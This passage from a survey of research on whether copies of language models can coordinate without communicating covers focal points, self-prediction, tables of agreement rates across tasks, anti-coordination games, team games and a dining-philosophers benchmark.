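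A copy can also look for an answer that stands out as a solution to the problem, even if few would pick it freely. This is called Schelling salience, and the bowl of rice among the desserts is an example. It can lead to a different answer than predicting what the partner would usually pick. When the models in the same experiment only had to name a positive number, 7 was the most common answer, at 37%, and only 6% of answers were 1. When they had to match, 79% of answers were 1, whereas models that correctly predicted the most common habit would have converged on 7. But the experiment cannot fully separate the two approaches, since a copy might also choose 1 because it wrongly expects its partner to favour that number.

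The third approach is superrational reasoning. A copy reasons that its partner is the same model facing the same problem, so the partner will reach the same conclusion. This argument is most useful in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the two players are bound to act alike, cooperation is the better choice. In a pure coordination game, however, every match has the same payoff. The argument implies a match whichever option the copy chooses, so it gives no reason to prefer one option to another.

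The promise isn't reliable either, because the software samples each copy's words separately. The argument can support a preference for a rule that leaves nothing to chance, such as taking the first option in alphabetical order. But there are many such rules, so copies that reason superrationally still need a focal point to choose the same rule.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told copies of 13 models that their counterparts were running the same model. In games that reward players for choosing alike, the copies tended to converge on the same action, which the researchers consider consistent with superrationality. But the experiment cannot show how much this information mattered, because every copy received it and copies with a shared habit could have converged without it.

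### How much the instruction to match adds

Aharon and colleagues gave models and people the same questions under three conditions, "pick", "guess" and "coordinate", so their results allow a rough estimate of how much trying to match adds to agreement. The scores below are average Normalised Coordination Indices, with the models merged by family. The last column is the "coordinate" score minus the "pick" score.

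| Questions and players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Amsterdam, Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 0.15 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 | 0.98 |
| Nottingham, Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 | 0.29 |
| Nottingham, Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 | 0.15 |

People gained three to seven times as much as the models. People started close to chance, so nearly all their success came from trying to match. The models started at about 2 and gained little.

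A high starting score leaves less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the difference. If every Nottingham question had five options, the highest possible score would be 5, and the agreement rate would have risen from 24% to 44% for people and from 44% to 50% for the Llama models. People would then have made about a quarter of the possible improvement, and the Llama models about a tenth. However, merging the scores lowers the maximum the models could realistically reach, because three models whose copies always agree can still choose three different options.

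Position bias may also hide a real change in how the models choose. With the three list orders used for each question, a model that always picks the first of five options scores about 2.3 on average. Suppose that under "coordinate" it switches half of its answers, at random, to a single focal option. Two runs then match about 47% of the time, which again gives a score of about 2.3. The model has begun to coordinate, but the gain is almost zero because the new matches replace matches that came from the shared orders.

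The "guess" scores are harder to reconcile with skilled prediction. They measure how often two guesses agree, not how often the guesses are right. If the models could tell which option their partners favoured, they would all guess that option, and their guesses would agree more often than their free choices. The Llama models' guesses agreed less often than their free choices in both sets of questions. However, the prompt described the partner only as another language model, so the models had to predict an unfamiliar model rather than a copy of themselves.

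The Nottingham question about prizes, whose options include chocolate, money and nothing, is the clearest case in which telling the models to match didn't help them. The models agreed 56% of the time when picking freely, 54% when coordinating and 38% when guessing. The rates for people were 29%, 87% and 72%. People converged on money once they had a partner to think about. The models most often chose chocolate when coordinating, and spread their guesses more evenly.

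The drop from 56% to 54% is too small to mean much, but it is striking that the models' agreement didn't rise when human agreement rose by 58 percentage points. Advice to choose the option most unlike the others raised the models' agreement to 65% under "coordinate" and 83% under "pick", and their most common choice was "nothing". They could find a distinctive option when told to look for one, but they followed the advice less consistently when the prompt also mentioned a partner.

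### Whether a model can predict its own copies

To predict a copy's habit, a model needs some knowledge of its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could acquire this knowledge. They asked models, for example, what the second character of their response to a certain prompt would be, and did not let them reason in writing before answering. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

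The researchers then trained other models on the same facts to test whether GPT-4o was using knowledge that another model would lack. Llama 3.1 70B, trained to predict GPT-4o, was right 36.6% of the time. Llama also had an advantage in predicting itself, with 48.5% accuracy against 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points over the models that predicted it.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it to predict its new behaviour. Its predictions then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, which suggests that it had not just memorised facts about itself.

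This skill did not clearly carry over to matching. On the Schelling Point test in OpenAI's evals repository, the original GPT-4o had a coordination gain of −0.05, so its copies agreed 5 percentage points less often when prompted to match. After self-prediction training, the gain was 0. Binder and colleagues describe this as low performance and report no clear improvement over suitable comparison models.

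There are two good reasons why the training might not have transferred. It taught GPT-4o to predict its response to a prompt it could read in full, but copies in the Schelling Point test receive the words in different orders, so each has to predict the response to a list whose order it cannot see. The trained models also failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, which would make it much harder to match a partner that reasons at length before choosing.

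Studies from 2026 conflict on whether models predict their own behavior better than other models do. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without special training on tasks such as predicting a particular word of their next response. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. In one task, which resembles a coordination game, a model writes ten clues to a secret word and a fresh copy has to guess the word. Almost every model scored above 90%, so the task could reveal little about whether guessing is easier when the clue writer and guesser are the same model.

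*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also supports a self-knowledge advantage. Models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations written by models from other families, even when the other models were stronger. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict itself and the other, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The October 2026 overview *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the results mixed.

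It is also unclear whether self-knowledge improves as models become more capable. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted patterns representing particular concepts into the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best, but they detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which covers twelve models from six laboratories, found no link between capability and how well models describe their own behaviour across contexts. The second result is more relevant to coordination games, because a copy has to predict a choice rather than report an internal state.

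Some of this dispute matters less for matching than for introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that existing evidence does not establish introspection in a strong sense, in which a model represents its own internal states as such. They point out that the results of Binder and colleagues are consistent with a model simulating the answer it would give. If a copy could do this reliably, that would be enough to predict a partner with the same prompt. The copy also wouldn't need to know itself better than an outsider does. If another model could predict its habits accurately from examples, the copy could use the same information.

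### Shared bias or mutual reasoning

A sceptic could argue that copies agree because they repeat patterns from the same training, not because they coordinate, and that they would give the same answers if they had no partner. The usual reply is that models' written reasoning shows them looking for a Schelling point, sometimes using that term.

Ballestero and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify this reasoning without telling it whether the prompt had rewarded matching. When matching was rewarded, the most common categories were secondary salience, which means reasoning about what a partner would find salient, and Schelling salience, which means reasoning about which answer is the natural meeting point. When models could pick freely, the most common were primary salience, which means choosing what stands out to oneself, and no strategy. Together, secondary and Schelling salience became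 68 percentage points more common when matching was rewarded, but agreement rose by only 14 points.

The written reasoning is therefore good evidence that models recognise the game, but weaker evidence that doing so determines their answers, because a copy can write several paragraphs about its partner and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

Asking the same questions with and without a reward for matching, with everything else unchanged, would settle whether the agreement comes only from shared bias. If it does, the answers should not change. Ballestero and colleagues came close to this design. They asked 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour, and ran each one 50 times per model in each condition. Because the questions had no list of options, position bias could not affect the results. Agreement between copies averaged 58% when models picked freely and 72%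 when they had to match. For people in the same experiment, the rates were 14% and 31%.

However, only the matching prompt told the models to think thoroughly. Extra thinking could have changed the answers even without a partner.

Two other results suggest that the advice to think wasn't the whole explanation. In a third condition, the prompt contained the same advice but rewarded copies for giving different answers, and agreement fell to 27%. The difference between 72% and 27% must come from the reward. GPT-4o wrote almost no reasoning in either of the first two conditions, yet its agreement rose from 54% in the first to 74% in the second.

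On these questions, models agreed more often when trying to match a partner than when picking freely, though much of their agreement did not depend on having a partner. The five models that agreed less than half the time when picking freely gained 27 percentage points on average, while the seven that started at 65% or above gained about 2.

Some models agreed less when they tried to match, which limited room for improvement cannot explain. Agreement between copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 89% to 79%, because the copies stopped giving their very consistent habitual answers and searched for a matching answer instead, which didn't always lead them to the same one. The question about professional athletes may show the same problem. When the models picked freely, 68% of the combined answers were LeBron James. When they tried to match, 37% were LeBron James and 34% were Lionel Messi, which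 lowered agreement across the pool from about 48% to 29%. Both athletes are sensible focal points, and the models had no common way to choose between them.

The average gain of 14 points probably understates how much the models' behaviour changed. When copies that share a habit of answering 7 all switch to 1 in order to match, the agreement rate may hardly rise even though every answer has changed. Detecting this change requires comparing the answers themselves.

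There is only weak evidence that the copies were reasoning about each other as copies. Trying to match also raised agreement between different models by 16 points, from 37% to 53%. This was slightly more than copies gained, although pairs of different models had more room to improve. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that the partner was an identical copy, agreement rose by only 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The models' reasoning changed much more, with a sharp increase in references to Schelling salience. Their matching seems to depend mainly on what would stand out to any language model, and very little on knowing that the partner is the same model.

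Binder and colleagues' retraining method could provide a more direct test. Researchers could train a model to favour a different number when it picks freely, then ask copies of that model to match each other's answers. The copies should switch to the new favourite if they predict each other's habits, but continue to answer 1 if they look for a number that stands out to everyone.

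## Numbers, words, dates and places: how the task changes agreement

Language models that have to name the same positive number mostly settle on 1, although there are infinitely many to choose from. When they have to name the same letter, with only 26 to choose from, they split between A and E. Agreement therefore depends more on whether one answer clearly leads the rest than on how many answers are possible, and tasks that look alike can differ a good deal in this.

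### Two options

*GPT-4 Schelling Points*, a set of informal notes on OpenAI's GPT-4, describes a very simple case. The model was told that several copies of it had to decide independently whether to take an unspecified action, and was asked what the other copies had decided. It always answered "yes".

In an early test, *Effect of Private Deliberation* (Poje, Brcic and colleagues, 2024) had two GPT-4 agents play heads or tails 15 times in a row, in ten separate sessions. Both agents averaged 0.98 points per game, or about 147 matches out of 150 if a match was worth one point. This result is less informative than the score suggests, because the agents exchanged messages and learned each other's choice after every game, so once they had matched they only had to repeat themselves. Agents that flipped coins until their first match and then stuck to that side would have averaged about 0.93. The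 researchers also asked GPT-4 for 100 numbers from each of three probability distributions, which it could not sample properly, but they did not test whether two agents could match on a number.

In an example from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI safety risks as games, the model has to choose the same option as its counterpart at another hospital without exchanging messages. It chooses "Alpha" because Alpha comes first in the alphabet and the scenario mentions it first. Both cues favour Alpha, so the example doesn't show which one the model would follow if they conflicted. If copies of the model read the options in different orders, they could rely only on the alphabet.

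### Short lists and the four principles of salience

Longer lists offer more ways to single out an option. Suppose two people have to choose the same house from five in a row. Kraus and colleagues proposed four principles for such choices. Uniqueness picks out the only house with some feature, such as a blue door, and uniqueness complement picks out the only house without some feature, such as a chimney. Centrality picks out the third house, because the row is symmetric around it. Extremeness picks out the tallest house or the smallest, so the four principles could together single out all five houses.

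Uniqueness and its complement also overlap. For example, the only house without a chimney is also the only one with an unbroken roof, so which principle applies depends on which feature people notice.

One of the Nottingham questions has a popular answer that none of the four principles obviously favours. The options are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who had to predict or match a partner overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, which Aharon and colleagues attribute to its place in most cultures as a time for rest and social gatherings. Saturday night shares its time of day with Sunday night, while the other three options each have a different one.

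The models mostly divided their answers between two of the five options. The "culture" prompt, which asks a model to choose as someone from Nottingham would, moved nearly all the answers to Saturday night. The Normalised Coordination Index, whose maximum on this question is 5, was 4.67 under "pick", 4.78 under "guess" and 4.74 under "coordinate", so two runs agreed at least 93% of the time under each of these instructions.

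The culture prompt switches to a human partner, but that can't explain the score under "pick", which involves no partner. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge about Saturday nights but seldom used it until the prompt mentioned Nottingham.

### What advice adds

Across all the questions, advice had a smaller and less consistent effect. The table shows the average index for each model family, first under "pick" and then under "coordinate". The "saliency" prompt recommends choosing an option entirely different from the others, and the "all-features" prompt defines and ranks the four principles.

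| Prompt | Amsterdam, Llama | Amsterdam, Qwen | Nottingham, Llama | Nottingham, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.02 / 2.24 | 1.77 / 1.92 | 2.21 / 2.50 | 1.99 / 2.14 |
| Culture | 2.34 / 2.59 | 2.98 / 2.80 | 2.48 / 2.66 | 2.47 / 2.31 |
| Saliency | 2.83 / 2.39 | 2.30 / 2.17 | 2.24 / 2.29 | 2.02 / 1.69 |
| All-features | 2.23 / 2.17 | 1.90 / 2.08 | 1.87 / 2.05 | 1.74 / 1.77 |

Only the culture prompt raised every score. Its largest effect under "coordinate" was on the Qwen models in Amsterdam, whose score rose from 1.92 to 2.80, while both families gained less than 0.2 in Nottingham. However, with this prompt the Qwen models agreed more often under "pick" than under "coordinate". The prompt seems to give models a common standard for choosing, which helps them match whether or not they are told to.

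The saliency prompt helped in Amsterdam but lowered both families' "coordinate" scores in Nottingham. The all-features prompt lowered them too, perhaps because it ranks uniqueness first. In the question about times of the week, three of the five times are unique in some respect, so two models could follow the prompt and still choose differently. Part of the drop may also come from position bias. With only three list orders, models that habitually take the first option score fairly high, and they lose that advantage if they give up the habit without agreeing on a replacement.

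Advice about culture also brought one model somewhat closer to people. Aharon and colleagues compared a mixture of human and GPT-oss-120B answers with human answers alone. On the Nottingham "coordinate" questions, the mixture scored 0.87 lower with the plain prompt and 0.49 lower with the culture prompt. It scored 1.04 lower with the saliency prompt, so advice that makes models agree with each other can take them further from human partners.

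The researchers partly blame the models' weaker Nottingham results on a preference for central options. When GPT-5.2 sorted the answers by principle, GPT-oss-120B's choices in Amsterdam were spread fairly evenly across the principles, though it used uniqueness less. In Nottingham its choices were concentrated on centrality, while people also used extremeness and uniqueness.

This finding is tentative because it describes one model at its highest reasoning setting, and because another model judged which options were central, which is hard to do for a list of prizes or states. The three list orders are a problem here too, because a model that often takes the first option will keep choosing the same few answers. If those happen to be central, the model will appear to prefer the centre.

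### Numbers in a range

Numbers are easier to analyse because they have a clear order that everyone knows. Aharon and colleagues describe such cases with the mathematics of symmetry. They group the options that players can't tell apart and call each group an orbit. If only one orbit has a single member, that member can be the focal point, because players don't then have to choose between equivalent options.

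Suppose two players have to choose the same number from 1 to 5. If they treat the two ends of the range as interchangeable, the orbits (sets of interchangeable numbers) are {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {3}, so only 3 is in a set by itself. If they instead treat 1 as the beginning, every number is in a set by itself, and they also have to agree on whether the beginning or the middle is more prominent.

Models from 2026 split in this way in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, published by an AI company. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 chose 3, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 1, so four of the ten possible pairs matched. Each model gave only one final answer, so they might split differently if asked again.

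The best candidate depends on the range. The centre of the range from 1 to 100 is 50.5, so reversing the range swaps 50 with 51 and leaves no number in its original place. In *GPT-4 Schelling Points*, GPT-4 still usually answered 50, and sometimes 1 at temperatures of 1 or more. The model may have favoured 50 because 50 is a round number and half of 100.

Ballestero and colleagues asked for any positive number, a range with no upper limit and so no centre. The models usually answered 1, the smallest number and the only extreme. People were less consistent, with 33% choosing 2 and 22% choosing 1.

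In the LessWrong experiment *Can LLMs coordinate?*, all five models chose 7 when instructed to match on a number from 1 to 10, although 7 is neither in the middle nor at either end of the range. Models also usually pick 7 when asked for a random number in that range, so the instruction to match may have contributed little to their agreement.

### Colours, months and cities

Ballestero and colleagues asked the same 16 models all 12 of their open-ended questions, so the answers are useful for comparing tasks. The table below shows the most common answer to each question when players had to match, and how often two randomly chosen answers would agree. The rates are approximate because they are calculated from the five most common answers. All the models' answers are pooled, so about 15 in 16 pairs come from two different models.

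| Topic | Models' top answer | Models' agreement | People's top answer | People's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car manufacturer | Toyota (98%) | 96% | Ford (47%) | 30% |
| Flower | Rose (94%) | 88% | Rose (84%) | 71% |
| Colour | Blue (82%) | 70% | Blue (60%) | 45% |
| Positive number | 1 (79%) | 64% | 2 (33%) | 18% |
| Food | Pizza (75%) | 59% | Pizza (43%) | 21% |
| Letter | E (50%) | 47% | A (73%) | 54% |
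| Shape | Circle (63%) | 45% | Square (49%) | 34% |
| Character trait | Honesty (57%) | 38% | Honesty (32%) | 12% |
| City | Paris (53%) | 37% | New York (50%) | 31% |
| Month | January (51%) | 30% | November (36%) | 22% |
| Athlete | LeBron James (37%) | 29% | Michael Jordan (28%) | 14% |
| Disease | Influenza (33%) | 20% | Cancer (51%) | 29% |

The number of valid answers is a poor predictor of how often models agree. There are only 12 months, but models matched on them about half as often as on positive numbers. Cars and diseases both have dozens of familiar names, yet agreement was highest for cars and lowest for diseases. Almost all the answers for cars were Toyota, while influenza, diabetes, cancer, COVID-19 and Alzheimer's disease each received more than a tenth of the answers for diseases.

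People agreed more often than the pooled models on letters and diseases, where people had a clearer favourite. Most people chose the first letter, while many models chose the most common letter in English. Knowing more about the options can give players more grounds for choosing, which may make them less likely to agree.

The answers about months suggest that people also used the date. The researchers recruited them on 24 November 2025, and November's share rose from 11% when people picked freely to 36% when they had to match. The models answered during the same month, but their prompts contained no date, and November was not among their five most common answers. Adding the date to the prompt would test whether models can use the same cue.

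The city question is the closest of the 12 to Schelling's puzzle about meeting in New York, although players only had to name a city. Everyone in the human group was in the United States, and half of them named New York. When models picked freely, 45% of answers were Tokyo and 39% were Paris. When they had to match, Tokyo fell to 8% and Paris rose to 53%, presumably reflecting a prediction that others would find Paris more prominent.

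Which model does better can also depend on whether the task uses symbols or text. *Research update*, a short note on coordination between copies, reports that Claude Sonnet consistently beat GPT-4o on tasks with symbols, while GPT-4o did better on all but one of the tasks with text. A benchmark made up mostly of one kind of task would therefore favour one model.

Familiar names may also make models look better at coordinating than they are. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports that leading models failed to coordinate in games designed for partners who have not trained together, even in very simple environments. The agents reasoned poorly about their partners and didn't use word meanings that could have helped them. Naming a famous city is much easier, because a model can find a good answer without working out a strategy.

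### Dates, times and code words

*GPT-4 Schelling Points* reports some of the few results on dates and times. The prompts told GPT-4 that other copies with exactly the same information had already chosen, and asked what they had picked. For a date in 2024, GPT-4 answered January 1 every time, even at the highest temperature. For a time of day, it nearly always answered 12:00 PM, the hour Schelling's students chose. But when asked for a date and a time together, it replied that it could not predict what other copies would do. The obvious answer was 12:00 PM on January 1, so the failure seems to come from the model's tendency to decline such questions rather than from a lack of focal points.

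Agreement was weaker on longer answers. At low temperatures, GPT-4 always gave "Coordination" as a code word, and variations such as "Coordinate" began to appear at a temperature of 1. For a code phrase, it gave "Coordinated Code Phrase" at a temperature of 0, but at 1 its answers ranged from "Aurora Borealis" to a sentence about a quick brown fox.

Longer answers give copies more chances to diverge. If two copies that have matched so far have an 80% chance of choosing the same next word, they will agree on a five-word phrase only 33% of the time. The notes don't include counts, and their writer found that the code word changed with the wording of the prompt. The notes are therefore better evidence of which answers GPT-4 favoured than of how often its copies would agree.

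### Open-ended prompts

*Can LLMs coordinate?* covers the widest range of prompts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each answered all 75 prompts once and scored a point for every match with another model. The results therefore measure only agreement between different models.

With four possible partners, the models averaged between 1.64 matches per prompt (Gemini) and 1.84 (GPT-5). Together they earned 644 of a possible 1,500 points, so two different models agreed about 43% of the time. First and last place were only 15 points apart over the whole experiment. A model can earn up to four points on a single prompt, so the ranking might well change with another set of prompts.

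Concrete prompts with a famous example worked well. For "A capital in Europe", models answered Paris. Some prompts that the experimenter wrote to rule out the most famous example also worked surprisingly well. For a minor town in the United States, four of the five models answered "Springfield". A commenter pointed out that Fairview and Midway are more common place names but Springfield is better known for being common, and recalled that *The Simpsons* used the name for that reason. For a minor lake, all five answered "pond", a kind of lake rather than the name of one. For an unusual phrase, four gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense.

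The models also disagreed on "an island", "a moon" and "an AI model", where the experimenter had expected full agreement. Grok answered "Grok" when asked for an AI model. It answered "llama" when asked for an animal, while the others chose dogs and cats. Four models named North Korea as the worst country, but Claude answered "None", perhaps because it knew the focal answer but was unwilling to single out a country.

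The prompt "A rich man" produced five different answers, including "A poor man", "nothing" and "If I were a Rich Man". One commenter thought the models had not understood the task and suggested adding an example to the instructions. The experimenter replied that the models' written reasoning showed they understood it, and that they gave odd answers when they could not find an obvious focal point. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment did not test instructions with an example, which could have helped to decide between them.

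Long answers were especially risky because they had to match word for word to score. When asked for the funniest joke, DeepSeek and Grok both chose the same one about two hunters, but it ran to more than 400 characters and their wording differed, so they scored nothing. When asked for the shortest joke, Claude and Gemini both answered "Dwarf shortage", which counted as a match.

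## Games in which copies must differ or act in teams

Suppose two copies of a model each control a robot, and the robots have to search a kitchen and a bedroom without communicating. If both copies choose the kitchen, neither robot searches the bedroom. This is an anti-coordination game, which rewards players for making different choices, so the tendencies that help copies match in other games make them more likely to fail here.

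Two copies given the same prompt agree at a rate of $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability that a copy picks option $i$. With $k$ options, this rate can be as high as 1 but no lower than $1/k$, which it reaches when all the options are equally likely. Copies in identical positions can therefore match every time but can't differ every time. For example, if two copies must choose different rooms and there are only two rooms, they will pick the same one at least half the time, however well they reason.

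Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a general version of this limit and calculate its effect over several moves. Suppose two agents have to collect eight objects, and an agent gets an object only if the other doesn't reach for it at the same time. The chance that they reach for different objects on the first move is at most 7/8. If they succeed each time, the limit is 5/6 with six objects left, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two. Multiplying these four limits gives at most a 27% chance of finishing in four moves, the fewest possible.

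### What can break the symmetry

Copies need something that distinguishes them to differ reliably. Yuan and colleagues tested this with copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, which had ten moves to collect eight objects. The researchers asked each copy to work out from the scene how the team should divide the work. At a temperature of 0, copies with identical descriptions finished in 0.7% of 150 games. Naming them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%, and naming them leader and follower raised it to 100%. Without labels, copies finished in only 11.3% of games even when the temperature was raised to 1. When both copies had to take the same object at once, they succeeded every time with or without labels.

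Giving the copies different labels isn't enough if they don't use them. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, a leader and a follower finished only 40.7% of the games at a temperature of 0.7. The word "leader" doesn't specify which objects the leader should take, so to differ on purpose, the copies must first settle on the same rule, such as sorting the objects by name and letting the leader take the first.

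The copies given the ordinary prompt tended to take the first item in their list. When one copy saw the list in reverse, success at dividing the objects rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, while success at choosing the same object fell from 96.7% to zero. So the same position bias can look like skill or incompetence, depending on the game and the order of the lists.

### Seven games for two players

Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models on games that reward matching and games that don't. Two models ran on their developers' servers (Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna), and the other 11 were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each copy was given a table of payoffs and told that its counterpart was running the same model. It had to maximise its own reward in a single round without messages. The two-player games had 2 to 10 actions, and the study covered about 53,000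 games.

Each copy gave a probability for every action, and the researchers used the two sets of probabilities to calculate the expected total payoff. They also rotated the action labels to counter position bias, which works only if the two copies see different rotations.

If the expected total payoff is $a$, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N \\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N \end{cases}$$

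Here $O$ is the best total payoff in the table and $W$ the worst. $N$ is the total payoff at the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, where "symmetric" means that both players follow the same strategy. The score is therefore 1 at the best joint outcome, 0 at that equilibrium and −1 at the worst outcome.

A score of zero is a low standard. Players who choose uniformly at random score zero in a pure coordination game where every match has the same payoff, but they can score much higher in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, with a total of 2, and the best total is 6. Random players average a total of 4.5, which gives a score of about 0.6.

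Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Luna and the open-weight models did.

| Game | What the players need to do | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Choose the same action | 0.86 to 1.00 | Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B close to the hosted models |
| Stag hunt | Both take a risk that pays only if shared | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
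| Public goods | Both contribute at their own expense | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Chicken | Avoid both holding firm | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, mostly near 0 |
| Battle of the sexes | Match, although each prefers a different option | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mixed, with −0.88 for Gemma 4 e4B |
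| Anti-coordination | Choose different actions | 0.86 to 1.00 | Below −0.5 for several Gemma models |

The Gemma models did worse at anti-coordination than they would have by choosing at random, because their copies chose the same action too consistently. With two actions and equal payoffs, a score of −0.5 means that the copies chose differently only 25% of the time. They could have scored 0 by choosing each action with a probability of 50%.

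Battle of the sexes rewards matching but requires one player to give way. Suppose the first player gets 3 and the second gets 2 if both choose A, these payoffs are reversed if both choose B, and both get nothing if their choices differ. Two copies that each insist on their own favourite get nothing. In the equilibrium where both choose randomly, each gets 1.2 on average.

Copies in identical positions can't reliably make different choices, so something must have distinguished the copies of GPT-5.6 Luna for them to do so well at anti-coordination. It was most likely their player numbers, since the researchers queried them as Players 1 and 2. The weaker models probably had a label too but didn't use it, though Sinishaw and colleagues attribute those models' failures to the lack of any such index.

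The high scores in coordination games are also weaker evidence of focal points than agreement on a number or a word. In these games, matching on one option can have a higher payoff than matching on another, so two copies may match by choosing the option with the highest payoff. That takes sensible reasoning about the payoff table, but the option doesn't need to stand out in any other way.

Telling a model that its partner is a copy can even make coordination worse, as *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports for a signalling game. One player sees a cat or a dog and can either switch on a light, which carries no penalty but has no agreed meaning, or take a penalty to remove a wall so that the partner can see the animal. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt described the partner as an identical copy. In that case it switched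 on the light whichever animal it saw, so the signal conveyed nothing. The description seems to have made GPT-5.2 too confident that the two players shared a convention.

Sinishaw and colleagues found that model size did not predict performance among the open-weight models. Averaged over the two-player games, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters beat Llama 3.1 with 8 billion at five of the nine action counts. Within the Gemma 3 family, however, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.50 with ten actions, against 0.16 for the 1-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model did very badly at anti-coordination. A model that settles more firmly on one answer does better in games that reward matching but worse in games that reward differing, so an average over both kinds of game can hide an effect of size on matching.

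### Teams of two or three

In the team games, four to six copies formed two teams, and payoffs depended only on how many members of each team chose each action. Sinishaw and colleagues ran only the open-weight models in these games, because every copy needs its own call and the hosted models would have cost too much. The results therefore exclude the models that performed best in the two-player games.

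With two actions, the results were mixed. All the models scored above zero in the threshold game, which pays both teams only if each has enough members choosing the right action. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored highest in that game (0.59) and in the congestion game (0.51), which pays less as more copies use the same resource. Eight of the 11 models scored below zero in the congestion game, in the team coordination game, and in "best shot", where one copy's costly effort can benefit everyone. Since the coordination game rewards teams for making similar choices, the need to differ can't explain all these failures.

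With three actions, most scores fell below zero. Only the threshold game produced clearly positive scores, with 0.24 for Gemma 4 e4B and 0.21 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In the coordination game, Gemma 4 e4B's score dropped from 0.13 to −0.12.

Adding a third action enlarges the payoff table from 16 cells to 100, because a team of three copies can split between two actions in four ways and among three actions in ten. But a two-player game with ten actions also has 100 cells, and the models did no worse there than in smaller games. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from predicting how several teammates will divide their choices. Each team game had only eight or nine trials, so small differences between models mean little.

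### The dining philosophers

Identical choices can also cause failures when copies share resources. In the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each waits for a second fork that a neighbour won't release. The result is a deadlock in which nobody can eat.

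In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had copies of one model play all five philosophers for up to 30 moves. The table shows how many of each model's 20 or 30 games ended in deadlock.

| Players | Moving at the same time | Moving in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
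| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

When the models moved at the same time, most did far worse than players choosing at random. GPT-5.2 may be an exception, since its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. Claude and Grok also got stuck when taking turns, in this case because they waited too often.

In one game with three philosophers, each copy of GPT-5.2 reasoned that a consistent order would help and took the fork on its right, which caused a deadlock. A fixed order can solve the problem, but not if everyone starts on the same side. When the prompt told even-numbered philosophers to start on the right and odd-numbered ones on the left, Gemini 2.5 Flash had no deadlocks in 20 games. Under that rule, some neighbours reach for the same fork first, and the one who doesn't get it waits without holding any fork, so the philosophers can't all end up holding one fork each.

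Advice to wait sometimes before acting also eliminated deadlocks, but the group ate less than half as much as under the odd-and-even rule. One round of messages barely helped Gemini, which still deadlocked in 87% of games, but three rounds before each move eliminated deadlocks. Larger groups deadlocked less often, because every philosopher has to hold exactly one fork for the game to lock. With ten philosophers and no messages, Gemini deadlocked in 10% of games.

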